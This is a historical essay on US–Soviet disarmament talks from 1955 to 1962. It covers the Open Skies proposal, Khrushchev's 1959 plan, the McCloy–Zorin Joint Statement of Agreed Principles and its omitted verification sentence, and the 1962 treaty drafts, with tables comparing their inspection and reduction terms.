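| Issue | Western position | Soviet position in March | Soviet position on 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troop ceilings | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | A one-third cut by each | Western figures accepted |
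| Elimination of nuclear weapons | At the end of the second stage of conventional cuts, though Britain and France offered a compromise | At the beginning of the second stage | Western timing accepted |
| Inspecting body | One body whose powers would grow | A temporary body, then a permanent one | One body |
| Moving to the next stage | After a report from inspectors already in position | On a fixed schedule | A fixed schedule of one year per stage |
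| Access for inspectors | Wherever they needed to go | Only to agreed places | Largely unchanged |

Moscow had accepted the main Western terms on reductions but few of those on inspection. In the first stage of the Soviet plan, inspectors would staff only fixed control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could watch for troops massing before a surprise attack. They would get wider access starting in the second stage. The plan also called for a ban on nuclear tests, which no great power had proposed before, and the closure of all overseas bases in 1956 and 1957. Any punishment for violations remained subject to the Security Council veto.

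The plan still put limits first, though it placed some inspectors on the ground early. In it, Moscow acknowledged that a government could make nuclear weapons in secret, and that a treaty claiming to prevent this "would create a false sense of security". Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." Yet the plan called for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. Clemens and Griffiths concluded that Moscow hoped better relations would make full inspection either acceptable or unnecessary. American experts had privately reached a similar view of the technical problem three years earlier, when the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission warned in its March 1952 letter that, as stocks grew, purely technical methods were becoming less able to show that a government had declared them all.

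Western delegates welcomed the plan. Jules Moch of France said it looked "too good to be true", and James Wadsworth, the American delegate, was gratified that Moscow had accepted so many Western ideas. But eight days later the Western governments had the subcommittee adjourn because of the coming summit. On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, announced that the United States was placing a "reservation" on all the positions it had taken before the summit. In practice this withdrew them while Washington reconsidered.

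The United States said officially that it needed more research into the problems of control that Moscow itself had raised. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) was blunter, explaining that Washington had proposed the ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men in 1952 because it believed the Communists would never accept it. When they did, American officials saw that they would have to abandon or drastically reduce their overseas bases, including those that supported NATO. In 1956 the United States instead offered a ceiling of 2.5 million, which the magazine described as a cut of about 14 per cent. On the same basis, a ceiling of 1.5 million would have meant a cut of nearly half.

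The magazine supported the Air Force and argued strongly for aerial inspection, so it had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed the American side. Its account of the motives in 1952 conflicts with Nitze's claim that the proposal was serious, though officials' motives may have differed. In a later exchange recorded by the U.S. State Department, the American delegation said it had chosen the higher ceiling partly because the Soviet Union would not accept comprehensive inspection at the start. That may well have been one reason, but the United States had itself proposed the lower ceiling when Soviet terms on inspection were worse. The evidence suggests that the United States retreated in 1955 mainly because it did not want the reductions.

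Soviet newspapers gave the reservation surprisingly little coverage. Clemens and Griffiths found that the official journal of the international Communist movement hardly mentioned it, and then only at the end of the year. They suggest that Moscow did not want to spoil its chances of better relations with Washington.

### Open Skies

Eisenhower made his own proposal at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, between the Soviet offer and the reservation. The two powers would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air, but neither would have to give up any weapons.

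American officials argued that regular aerial photographs would make it harder to hide preparations for an attack, because they would show airfields, missile sites and troop movements. An attacker with nuclear weapons could hope to destroy the other side's forces before they struck back only by surprise. Once both sides felt safer, they could agree on reductions more easily, which is why American officials called the plan a "gateway to disarmament".

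The Americans also left reductions out because they could not agree among themselves on what should follow. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon, the State Department and Stassen's office were divided on the question, as were the Army and the Air Force within the Pentagon. When Soviet delegates asked to see the next steps in writing, the Americans had no answer. Britain and France were also uneasy, because their voters wanted progress on reductions.

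Open Skies was an extreme form of verification-first, because it proposed inspection without naming the cuts that might follow. Bulganin's first objections, on 4 August, were mild. He said that both countries were so large that a government could hide anything, and that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries. The United States addressed his second point within weeks by adding overseas bases to the plan. Soviet spokesmen then began to say that the photographs would help the American air force choose its targets, and that Washington wanted control without disarmament.

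The exchange would have been unequal, because Moscow would have given up a great deal of secrecy for pictures it could already obtain. The magazine estimated that anyone could photograph 99 per cent of American territory from a hired aeroplane, whereas American reconnaissance aircraft could not get far past the Soviet frontier without being shot down.

In November Molotov offered to consider aerial photography in the final stage of disarmament, along with the prohibition of atomic weapons. Although he presented this as a change of order, it was close to a refusal, because both governments had already admitted that they knew no way to enforce the elimination of nuclear weapons. Moscow also refused to discuss the early-warning scheme until the two sides had agreed on force levels. The magazine described the ceiling of 1.5 million troops as what the Soviets wanted in return for aerial inspection.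 A trade of photographs for troop cuts was therefore at least conceivable, but Washington was unwilling to make the cuts and Moscow may never have meant to allow the flights.

Both sides softened their terms in 1956. In March the Soviet Union proposed cuts in conventional forces, supervised by a body that would be set up at least a month before the first reductions. Its inspectors could visit military units, depots, bases and arms factories. Clemens and Griffiths concluded that the Soviet Union had apparently agreed to inspection of conventional armaments as well as of disarmament, and noted that most commentators had overlooked this. If they were right, the Soviet Union had briefly offered much of what it later denounced as espionage. The proposal did not cover nuclear stocks, however, and in April 1957 the Soviet Union replaced it with a plan that did not mention unimpeded access and postponed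 control posts at airfields until a second stage.

In the summer of 1956 the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, stopped insisting that aerial inspection come first, and hinted that the United States would accept a small trial area to begin with. In November Bulganin offered to allow aerial photography for 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and Soviet-bloc forces in Europe. This zone would have covered much of NATO's defences but little Soviet territory. By then the two governments were arguing more about whose territory aircraft should fly over, and less about whether flights should begin before disarmament was complete.

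### Khrushchev's programme of September 1959

The subcommittee came closer to agreement on limited measures in the summer of 1957, but the Western powers would not put any of them, including a test ban, into effect unless Moscow accepted the whole package. On 27 August, the day after the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, its delegate attacked the talks in a 90-minute speech. Moscow then left the subcommittee for good. On 18 September 1959, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the General Assembly that every state disarm completely within four years.

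The government declaration that accompanied his speech, reprinted by Potyarkin and Kortunov, divided the work into three stages:

1. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would reduce their forces to 1.7 million men each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. Their weapons would fall in proportion, and other states would accept levels to be negotiated.
2. All states would disband their remaining forces and close their bases abroad.
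3. They would destroy nuclear weapons, missiles, military aircraft, and chemical and biological weapons. They would also abolish war ministries and general staffs, keeping only police with small arms.

An international body would supervise each measure, with powers that grew as disarmament advanced. Its inspectors would have "free access to all objects of control" only when all the measures were complete. The body might also photograph countries from the air at that point, so a form of Open Skies would come at the end. Governments could not suspend the timetable or attach new conditions to it, which ruled out the Western practice of waiting for a satisfactory report before starting the next stage.

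The declaration explained this order, starting from the overlap between civilian and military atomic plants. That overlap had led the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants to recommend international ownership. The Soviet government concluded instead that full inspection was impossible while states distrusted each other, and that anyone who demanded it before disarmament was blocking an agreement.

The Soviet argument that disarmed states would have nothing to hide holds only for states that have kept their promise to disarm. By the time inspectors could search freely, they would have had no full count from earlier years to check whether a government had declared all its bombs. The Soviet government itself said in 1955 that hidden bombs could escape control.

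Leaving nuclear weapons until last was a surprising reversal for Moscow, which had demanded since 1946 that they go first or at least early. Clemens and Griffiths thought this order might have given both powers some protection while they gave up their armies. They also noticed a flaw in it, since the second stage would disband all the men needed to operate the weapons.

Western governments did not reject Khrushchev's goal. Lloyd, by then British foreign secretary, had outlined his own three-stage plan the day before Khrushchev spoke, and in November the General Assembly urged governments to work out a solution. Western governments objected partly to the order, because the Soviet programme would have disbanded whole armies before inspectors could look freely for hidden weapons. But Clemens and Griffiths judged that all the Soviet plans of this period contained too many one-sided measures to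 be a basis for agreement. The clearest example is the closure of foreign bases, which would have sent American troops back across an ocean while Soviet territory still bordered Europe.

Khrushchev also offered limited steps if the West was not ready for complete disarmament. The declaration's proposals included an inspection zone and troop reductions in Europe, and it recommended the plan of 10 May 1955 as a sound basis for agreement. When a new ten-nation committee met in Geneva in March 1960, the Soviet delegation still put complete disarmament first. In June the Soviet government changed the order again and moved the elimination of missiles and other delivery vehicles to the first stage.

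## The agreed principles of 1961 and the sentence left out

The Soviet Union walked out of the ten-nation committee in June 1960, the month it revised its plan. On 30 March 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union told the UN General Assembly that they would discuss restarting negotiations. President Kennedy chose John McCloy to represent the United States in these talks. McCloy was a lawyer and banker who had been High Commissioner in occupied Germany and had sat on Acheson's atomic energy committee in 1946. Valerian Zorin, who had made the 90-minute speech against the disarmament talks in 1957, represented the Soviet Union.

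American and Soviet negotiators met in Washington from 19 to 30 June, in Moscow from 17 to 29 July, and in New York from 6 to 19 September. The next day, Zorin and Stevenson gave the General Assembly the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961), which contained eight principles that both governments recommended as a guide for future talks. The principles leave out an American sentence about checking the weapons that states would keep, because Zorin refused to accept it.

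### Washington: what to talk about

McCloy and Zorin at first disagreed about the purpose of their meetings. According to the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, McCloy wanted to settle which countries would negotiate and within what framework. Zorin wanted to discuss the disarmament programme before the choice of countries.

McCloy's two-paragraph opening draft used the phrase "controlled universal disarmament" in place of Khrushchev's "general and complete disarmament". It also called for states to move to a new stage only after a decision that they had carried out and verified the previous one. The Soviet plans of 1955 and 1959 had instead moved from stage to stage on a fixed timetable.

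At the eleventh session, on 30 June, McCloy and Zorin mainly discussed whether all the measures had to go into a single treaty. McCloy wanted to be free to carry out small measures as soon as governments agreed on them. According to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, Zorin suspected that the Americans would use such measures to get control over armaments without ever disarming. He also asked why, if Washington accepted a time limit for each measure, it would not add these up to set a limit for the whole programme. But he did not rule out separate measures, and he suggested that an Indian resolution of 1960 might offer common ground.

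The veto was another obstacle. Moscow wanted international bodies to be run by a "troika" of officials, one each from the Western, Communist and neutral countries, any of whom could block a decision. A June 1961 memorandum published by the U.S. State Department cites an American diplomat's view that Moscow had overplayed its hand by saying bluntly that, until disarmament was complete, international controls were impossible without a veto.

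### What Khrushchev told McCloy

During the Moscow round McCloy travelled to the Black Sea coast and spent nearly twelve hours over two days with Khrushchev. McCloy reported in the State Department's *Telegram 308 from Moscow, July 28* that ninety per cent of the conversation was about Berlin. The rest of the conversation is recorded in a Soviet transcript, so the wording is the note-takers'.

On 26 July, Khrushchev told McCloy that an agreement on general and complete disarmament should allow no veto, no troika and no forbidden territory, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). McCloy asked whether he meant at the end of the process. "No, in the process of disarmament," Khrushchev answered. He added that states could not disarm first and monitor afterwards, because a state that cheated could then deceive the honest ones.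 This went well beyond his 1959 programme, which gave inspectors free access only when every measure was complete.

McCloy then added that inspectors had to know which weapons a country kept as well as which it destroyed. He used simple algebra to explain that an inspector who knows *b*, the quantity destroyed, cannot work out the remainder without also knowing *a*, the quantity at the start.

Khrushchev replied that nobody could find out how many bombs a country had hidden. McCloy said that this was exactly the problem. Khrushchev proposed destroying all the missiles, launch pads, aircraft and bases, so that hidden bombs would not matter. McCloy objected that a government could hide launchers in forests or mountains as well, or close three bomb factories and secretly build three more. In a disarmed world, he said, a single hidden bomb would matter enormously.

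He also compared a disarming country to a dog that needed to be cleared of fleas, with some assurance that no new ones would appear. Khrushchev said he was in favour of catching the fleas and counting them. That sounds like consent, though he may have been agreeing only to a count of the weapons given up.

By the next morning Khrushchev had read a speech by Kennedy on Berlin, which he took as an ultimatum, and he asked how anyone could discuss disarmament while the Americans were arming. Even so, he says in the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) that each stage should have its own monitoring to confirm that everyone was carrying out its terms, and that nobody should "poke his nose" into what the next stage would cover.

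He gave three reasons for limiting inspection in this way:

- Monitoring that came before disarmament would be "nothing other than intelligence".
- A look at Soviet forces might lead the Americans to abandon disarmament. The translation is unclear about whether he expected them to find the Soviet Union weaker than they had thought, or themselves. Either discovery could have this effect, since a government that finds itself ahead may want to stay there and one that finds itself behind may want to catch up.
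- The Soviet Union regarded missiles and nuclear weapons as its main arms, and it would let nobody near its missile sites while the United States had bases on foreign territory.

The first reason is a good argument against counting all weapons before any cuts, as Truman had proposed in 1951, but not against McCloy's request for a count while the cuts were under way. The second is also mainly an argument against counting early, though it could apply whenever the count took place. The third does answer McCloy, because it makes inspection of the remaining missiles depend on the closure of American bases abroad, which Washington had been unwilling to accept in 1955.

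In the meantime Khrushchev offered inspectors at railway junctions, main roads, ports and airfields, much as in the plan of 10 May 1955. He also let the Americans choose whether the two sides would first eliminate missiles and other delivery vehicles, as he preferred, or begin with ground weapons and keep missiles for some time as a deterrent.

Kennedy's speech probably did not cause the harder line of the second day. As McCloy left, Khrushchev told him that Zorin would give him a Soviet draft of the principles on the aircraft. Officials must therefore have already written the draft, which took the same approach to control.

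### How the wording of the control rule changed

The Soviet draft worried the American embassy in Moscow because it was reasonable. The embassy warned in the State Department's *Telegram 305 from Moscow, July 28* that the draft would have great appeal in the United States and that Washington could no longer say Moscow refused to discuss principles. The embassy also proposed amendments, and the three that concerned the paragraph on control appear in the final text with small changes.

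| Subject | Soviet draft of 27 July | American amendment of 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of control | Control should "correspond to the extent, scope and nature of" the disarmament measures | Control should depend on "the requirements for verification" of the measures |
| When control is most thorough | Under the conditions of general and complete disarmament | During disarmament and after it |
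| Access for inspectors | Free access | Free access "as necessary" |

The first change matters most. A small cut justifies only a little inspection if inspection must correspond to the size of the cut, but it may require a full count if inspection depends on what is needed to verify the cut. The second change removed the Soviet idea that thorough control should come only after disarmament. The third was less clearly to the Americans' advantage, because a host government could dispute what "as necessary" meant.

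McCloy did not present these amendments in Moscow. In the State Department's *Telegram 295 to Moscow, July 28*, Secretary of State Rusk told him to propose a recess. Rusk wanted a report on the Khrushchev talks and time to consult the allies. He also thought a new draft might keep the discussion focused on an American text.

Zorin was somewhat irritated by the news. According to the State Department's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 29*, he said the Soviets had gone more than halfway but could not negotiate with themselves. He suggested resuming in September rather than on 10 August, as Rusk had proposed.

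By then East Germany had built the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. Rusk's instructions for New York, in the State Department's *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2*, were to avoid unnecessary concessions. He wrote that agreeing on principles in such circumstances would be "a sham rather than reality", but that he would reconsider if Moscow made fundamental concessions. The instructions included a new eight-paragraph American draft, close to the text the two governments finally issued.

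### The eight principles

1. The goal is disarmament that is general and complete, together with reliable ways of settling disputes peacefully.
2. States keep only the non-nuclear forces they need for internal order, and they provide agreed manpower for a United Nations peace force.
3. The programme covers armed forces, bases, arms production, weapons of mass destruction, delivery vehicles, military training and military spending.
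4. Disarmament proceeds in stages with time limits, and a decision follows each stage before the next begins.
5. The measures are balanced so that nobody gains a military advantage at any stage.
6. Strict international control applies from beginning to end, under an International Disarmament Organization.
7. Stronger institutions for keeping the peace accompany disarmament.
8. Negotiators seek the widest agreement at the earliest date, and early measures may go ahead if they form part of the whole programme and do not delay it.

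The eighth principle settled the dispute over a single treaty by allowing both approaches. The fourth, fifth and sixth principles deal with the order of inspection and reductions.

Under paragraph 4, states move to the next stage after a review and a decision that they have carried out and verified all the measures of the previous stage, and that any extra inspection arrangements for the next stage are, "when appropriate, ready to operate". McCloy's draft of 19 June had required only that governments had agreed on those arrangements, so a stage could have begun before they were ready to operate. The final text requires verification of each stage before the next begins, but it does not fix the order of inspection and reductions within a stage.

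Paragraph 4 does not specify who decides on the move to the next stage, or by what vote. The words "without veto" appear only in paragraph 6, where they refer to inspectors' access, so a great power could still have claimed a veto over the move. Paragraph 4 also lacks the overall deadline that Zorin had asked for. Adding up the stage limits, as he suggested, would not have produced one, because the reviews between stages have no time limit. A government that disliked the next stage could have kept a review going indefinitely.

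Paragraph 5 requires disarmament to be balanced so that "at no stage" could any state or group of states gain military advantage. This protects states if disarmament stops halfway, which paragraph 4 makes possible. But paragraph 5 gives no way of measuring advantage, and each government could use it to defend its own order of inspection and cuts. The Americans could argue that cuts without a count of weapons would favour whichever side had hidden some. The Soviets could argue that a count would shift the balance, because it would reveal the location of missiles that depended on secrecy while American bases stayed where they were.

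Paragraph 6 calls for control strict enough to give "firm assurance that all parties are honouring their obligations". The "nature and extent" of that control depend on what is needed to verify the measures being carried out in each stage. Inspectors get "unrestricted access without veto", but only to the places they need to visit for effective verification.

If a state had to cut its missiles by 30 per cent in the first stage, an American could read paragraph 6 as requiring assurance that the state was honouring the cut, and therefore a count of the missiles it kept. Inspectors would then need access to any place where missiles might be, and the state could not veto their visits.

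A Soviet reader could start from a different phrase and argue that the measure being carried out in this stage is the destruction of the surplus missiles. On this reading, verification requires access to the place where those missiles are destroyed, and inspectors may go there without a veto. They have no right to visit the other launching sites until a later stage requires the destruction of the missiles there.

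The American reading fits the text better, since an obligation to cut forces by a percentage concerns the whole force. But the Soviet reading has some support, because the paragraph links control to "the disarmament measures being carried out" and describes the organization's task as control over disarmament. The Americans wanted one more sentence to rule out the Soviet reading.

### The omitted sentence

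The sentence said in substance that inspectors should verify both that states made the agreed reductions and that the forces and weapons they kept did not exceed agreed levels at any stage. It does not appear in the legible parts of the American draft of 2 September, but it was in the version McCloy presented on 14 September. McCloy had already made the same demand to Khrushchev in July.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961) records that Zorin said he wanted strict control at each step, but that control beyond the disarmament measures would be intelligence collection. McCloy denied that the United States wanted to spy and maintained that reductions required adequate inspection. By 18 September Zorin had accepted the whole American draft except for the one sentence.

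The Americans then had to decide whether to sign without it. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator in the test-ban talks, recommended on balance that they should. They admitted that people might take the statement to mean more than it did, but thought that refusing would do more harm. The United States had repeatedly offered to start negotiations without any agreed principles, so refusing now because one point was missing would look strange. The Soviets could say that the Americans were looking for an excuse.

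They also saw a propaganda gain. The public had associated general and complete disarmament with Khrushchev since 1959, and a joint statement would end this "Soviet monopoly" and give the idea "a distinctly American twist". They argued that deleting the sentence did not require the United States to change its position, and Zorin had agreed that both sides could reserve the question for later.

To protect the American position, they proposed to state it in four other places. They would file with the United Nations a memorandum they had already given the Soviets. McCloy would write to Zorin to restate the demand and say the United States would keep pressing it. The American disarmament plan, due within days, would include the demand, and American speakers would repeat it in the UN debate. They also wanted officials to tell journalists that disarmament was not "just around the corner".

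Rusk discussed the proposal by telephone with McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, on the afternoon of 19 September. According to a note of the call, which the State Department printed with the telegram, Rusk was sure they could live with the statement if officials explained it carefully to the press. "It is not a disarmament agreement or plan," he said, only a statement of principles that future negotiations would take fully into account.

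McCloy sent his letter to Zorin on 20 September, the day the joint statement came out. He quoted the missing sentence and called it a key part of the American position. He thought the rest of the statement already implied it, because a treaty that set ceilings on forces had to let inspectors check those ceilings. Zorin replied the same day that his government favoured effective control over disarmament but resolutely opposed control over armaments, which he called legalized espionage.

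McCloy's claim was logically reasonable, but it could not describe what the two governments had agreed, because the Soviet government had rejected the point in writing the same day. The letters therefore left each government free to sign paragraph 6 with its own interpretation in mind, knowing the other's.

### How much the two governments had agreed

In later disputes, the joint statement would have ruled out a fixed timetable that moved states to the next stage whatever the inspectors had found, and it would have stopped a government from vetoing a visit that paragraph 6 allowed. Moscow had moved a long way on both points since 1959. The Americans had also made concessions by accepting complete disarmament as the goal and by agreeing to paragraph 6, which tied inspection to disarmament measures and so gave no support to plans like Open Skies that offered inspection without cuts.

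The statement left open whether inspectors could count the missiles a state kept, who would decide that a stage was complete, and who would command the peace force. Paragraph 3 called for bases to be dismantled but did not specify whether those on foreign soil had to be removed early, although Khrushchev had made access to his missile sites depend on their removal.

Rusk's description was accurate. The two governments had agreed on a goal and some rules of procedure, and these were real concessions even if the American motive was partly propaganda. They had not agreed on the inspection that the first large cut would require. McCloy and Dean knew this when they recommended signing, and treated the statement as a limited step that removed an obstacle to negotiations.

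The United States and the Soviet Union had not yet agreed on who should negotiate. They settled this only at the end of the year, when the General Assembly endorsed the Eighteen-Nation Committee, which added eight neutral countries to the ten that had met in 1960. France refused to take part.

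## The American and Soviet drafts of 1962 compared

The Eighteen-Nation Committee began work in Geneva on 14 March 1962. The next day the Soviet delegation presented a complete draft treaty of 48 articles. The Americans relied on their programme of September 1961 until 18 April, when they presented a more detailed plan. In a statement that opens the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's pamphlet *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), President Kennedy called the plan the most comprehensive and specific set of disarmament proposals that any country had ever made. The agency acknowledged in its foreword that the text was an outline and not a draft treaty.

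The outline was more specific about weapons than the Soviet draft was. It sorted them into ten categories, mostly by the weight of an aircraft or the range of a missile, and named the American bombers and missiles that belonged in the heaviest one. It was vaguer about inspection and left many of the details to an annex that the parties still had to write.

Zorin and Dean (1962) reported in *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen* that, after 46 full meetings, the committee had provisionally accepted a working preamble, with alternative wordings where the two sides differed. At that point the committee was still drafting the first part of the treaty.

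### The terms side by side

Both drafts had three stages and followed the joint statement of 1961 closely, in places word for word. Potyarkin and Kortunov print the Soviet text with its later amendments, and Stevenson attached the August 1962 amendments to the American outline. The table combines the original drafts with the changes made in 1962.

| Subject | Soviet draft of 15 March | American outline of 18 April |
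|---|---|---|
| Length of stages | 15 months, 15 months and one year; from July, 18 months, 24 months and one year | Three years, three years, then a period still to be agreed |
| Delivery vehicles | All go in stage one; from September, all except a small agreed number of missiles | 30 per cent go in stage one, half of the remainder in stage two, the rest in stage three |
| Conventional arms | Weapons of disbanded units go in each stage; from July, 30 per cent, then 35 per cent of the original total, then the rest | 30 per cent, then half of the remainder, then the rest |
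| Troop ceilings for each of the two powers | 1.7 million (from July, 1.9 million), then 1 million, then police only | 2.1 million, then 1.05 million, then forces for internal order only |
| Foreign bases | All close in stage one, and all troops abroad go home | No separate rule; agreed bases at home and abroad close in stage two, the rest in stage three |
| Nuclear warheads | Production ends and all warheads go in stage two | Production of bomb material ends in stage one; stocks fall to a minimum in stage two; the last warheads go in stage three |
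| What inspectors see | Destruction of weapons and closure of factories and bases; the nuclear industry from stage two; any place once disarmament is complete | Destruction of weapons in depots; declared factories and test sites; retained arms, with access widening to the whole country by the end of stage three |
| Who decides on transition | The International Disarmament Organization | Its Control Council, or the Security Council if a permanent member objects; from August, two-thirds of the Control Council, including both powers |

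The stages in the original Soviet draft add up to three and a half years, although the draft set four years for the whole process. Governments would use the other six months, between the treaty's entry into force and the start of disarmament, to set up the International Disarmament Organization. In July Gromyko offered to lengthen the first two stages, for a total of five years.

The July amendments brought the two plans much closer on conventional arms. The Soviet delegation accepted the American cut of 30 per cent for the first stage and proposed a further cut of 35 per cent of the original total for the second. The Americans wanted to halve whatever remained after the first stage, which also came to 35 per cent of the original total. Under either plan, a country with 100 tanks would keep 70 after the first stage, 35 after the second and none after the third.

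The Soviet delegation also added several measures against accidental war that were already in the American outline, including advance notice of large troop movements and fast communications between heads of government. The troop ceilings were further apart than the difference between the two numbers, because the Soviet ceiling of 1.9 million included civilian employees, while the American ceiling of 2.1 million covered only full-time uniformed personnel.

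The drafts differed most on delivery vehicles and foreign bases. In its first stage, the Soviet draft abolished all submarines and every missile, aircraft, surface ship and gun that could carry a nuclear weapon. Moscow argued that this would remove the danger of nuclear war at the start. In the same stage, every country would close its bases abroad and bring its troops home. Until the destruction was complete, warships would have to stay in their own territorial waters, and aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons in their own airspace. These rules would have affected the United States immediately, because it depended on forces overseas to defend its allies.

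The plans also differed on who would keep the peace in a disarmed world. The Americans wanted a United Nations force so strong that no state could challenge it, and would not rule out giving it nuclear weapons. The Soviet draft relied on police units that each country would lend to the Security Council. Their commanders would come in equal numbers from the Western, Communist and neutral countries and would decide everything by agreement. This was in effect a troika, though Khrushchev had told McCloy in 1961 that there would be none in an agreement on complete disarmament.

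### One hundred missiles under each plan

Suppose a country declares 100 long-range missiles of a single type. The table shows what would happen to them under the American outline and the original Soviet draft if the country built no replacements and nobody delayed a stage.

| Time after the treaty takes effect | American outline: missiles left | What inspectors could confirm | Soviet draft: missiles left | What inspectors could confirm |
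|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | Only that the country has declared 100 | 100 | Nothing, because governments are still setting up the inspectorate |
| 1 year | 90 | That it destroyed 10, and that some of the 90 are where it declared them | No fixed number | That it destroyed those scrapped so far |
| 2 years | 80 | That it destroyed 20, and more of what remains | 0 (since month 21) | That it destroyed 100, with their launching pads, and closed the factories |
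| 3 years | 70 | That it destroyed 30, and more of what remains | 0 | That it also destroyed the warheads it handed over |
| 6 years | 35 | That it destroyed 65, and most of what remains | 0 | From year four, whatever a search of any place shows |
| End of American stage three | 0 | That it destroyed 100, and that a search of the whole country found no others | 0 | As before |

In each year of the American first stage, the country would move ten missiles into depots while inspectors watched. Later that year it would destroy the missiles or convert them to peaceful uses, and dismantle any fixed launching pads they had used. Inspectors could easily confirm all of this.

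Under the American outline, inspectors would know less about the missiles a country kept than about those it destroyed, because inspection would widen only as disarmament advanced. The outline suggested, as one possibility, dividing each country into zones and opening more of them over time. If a country started with 100 missiles, inspectors would have watched the destruction of ten by the end of the first year and perhaps seen a fraction of the other 90. By proposing this, the Americans accepted some risk that weapons would stay hidden for years.

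If a government declared 100 missiles but owned 120, while its rival owned and declared 100, the American plan would leave the cheating government with 110 missiles against 90 after one year, 90 against 70 after three years and 55 against 35 after six. Its 20 hidden missiles would give it a monopoly only at the end of the third stage, by which time inspectors would have covered the whole country.

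Under the original Soviet plan, a cheating government would have the same monopoly after 21 months. Inspectors would not get a clear right to go anywhere at any time until 27 months later, at the end of the fourth year. By then the honest government would have destroyed its warheads too.

The Soviet text can be read more generously, as requiring inspectors to check whether any missiles were left, because they were to control the execution of an article that abolished all missiles. On 1 August Zorin, now the Soviet delegate in Geneva, promised complete verification throughout Soviet territory. But he explained that the missiles would be destroyed "before the eyes of the international inspectors", and did not describe a check for any that remained.

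Five days later, the Canadian delegate, E. L. M. Burns, replied that this was satisfactory as far as it went but was only half an answer (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting*, 1962). He asked how anyone would check that the missiles brought out for destruction were the only ones. The West, he said, would not destroy its own missiles until teams had searched every place in the Soviet Union and its allies' territory where others might be hidden. Those teams would learn the exact position of every Soviet missile before it was destroyed, which was what Moscow said it feared. Burns asked Zorin how he proposed to resolve this dilemma and complained that earlier questions had gone unanswered.

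Burns thought inspectors could verify a gradual reduction without such great difficulties. He was right that a gradual reduction would postpone the difficulties, since a few hidden missiles matter little while each side still has 70. The last cut to zero would require the same certainty under either plan, but under the American plan inspectors would have at least six years of experience by then.

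The April outline let states keep making limited numbers of weapons during the first stage if they scrapped an extra weapon of the same category for each new one. The combined destructive power of larger aircraft and missiles also had to fall. On 1 August Zorin objected that states could destroy worn-out weapons while producing better ones, using disarmament as a cover for rearmament.

Dean presented an amendment on 6 August that met much of this objection. Under it, a new missile could replace only one of the same type, and states could not test new types or expand their factories. If the country in the example built two missiles in the first year, it would have to scrap 12 to get down to 90. It could not replace an old B-52 bomber with a new Minuteman missile. Dean in turn complained that the Soviet draft was unclear about when production would stop during the first stage, and that production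 might continue almost to the end of that stage.

### Who could stop the process

The joint statement of 1961 required a decision before each new stage but left open who would make it and how they would vote.

In the original American outline, the Control Council of the International Disarmament Organization would review each stage during the stage's last three months. The major powers would have permanent seats on the council, and other countries would take turns in the remaining seats. A permanent member that thought the conditions for moving to the next stage did not exist could have the current stage extended by up to three months. If any permanent member still objected after that, the question would go to the Security Council.

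France, which was boycotting the Geneva talks, could then have used its Security Council veto to hold the United States and the Soviet Union at 70 per cent of their missiles, even if both wanted to cut further. The Nationalist government on Taiwan, which held China's seat, could have done the same.

According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Forty-Ninth Meeting* (1962), the Romanian delegate, Macovescu, argued on 5 June that the transition rules gave every big power numerous chances to end disarmament and resume the arms race. He also objected that moving to the second stage depended on studies and subjective judgements as well as on completed cuts. The outline did require such studies, including one on how to reduce and eventually abolish stocks of nuclear weapons.

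On 8 August the Americans amended the rule so that the Control Council would decide by a two-thirds majority that included both the United States and the Soviet Union, applying "specified criteria". If a permanent member objected, the council could extend the stage by up to three months and would then vote again under the same rule. The amendment removed the Security Council from the decision and reduced the number of governments with a veto from five to two. The criteria partly answered Macovescu's complaint about subjective judgements, but the amendment did not list any, nor did it settle what would happen if the second vote failed.

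The Soviet draft let the International Disarmament Organization decide, without a veto, whether a stage was complete, but did not specify which of its bodies would vote. The two candidates, the Control Council and the conference of all parties, both took important decisions by a two-thirds majority. The draft left the number of council seats blank but required proper representation of Western, Communist and neutral countries. If each group had held a third of the seats, Communist and neutral members together could have declared a stage complete over Western objections. Western and neutral members could also have outvoted the Communists. The Security Council, where the veto still applied, would decide how to respond to violations.

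Neither government would probably have cut its missiles in half just because other countries had outvoted it. The American amendment put into writing a veto that both governments would have had in practice. But a written veto also gave a government that was ahead a lawful way to keep its lead. After the first stage, a country that started with 300 missiles against its rival's 100 would still have 210 against 70. It could then veto further cuts and give inspection as the reason.

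The American outline also let states outside the treaty delay disarmament. The second stage could not begin until every militarily significant state had joined, and the third could not begin until every state with armed forces had. The militarily significant states would almost certainly have included Communist China, which Washington did not recognize and which had no seat in Geneva. Before the third stage, even a small country with an army could have given grounds for a halt by staying out.

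These conditions made sense because the two powers could not disarm while a third kept its weapons. The Soviet draft dealt with the same problem at the start by requiring all five permanent members of the Security Council and their military allies to ratify the treaty before it took effect. This would have made the treaty harder to start but left fewer governments able to stop it halfway.

### The crowded first stage and the undated last one

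Western delegates thought the Soviet plan put too much into its first stage. Within 15 months, later extended to 18, governments would have to destroy all their missiles, bombers and submarines, and much of their surface fleets and artillery. They would also have to dismantle weapons factories, close every foreign base, bring the troops home and cut their armies. An inspectorate that had existed for six months at most would have to monitor all of this.

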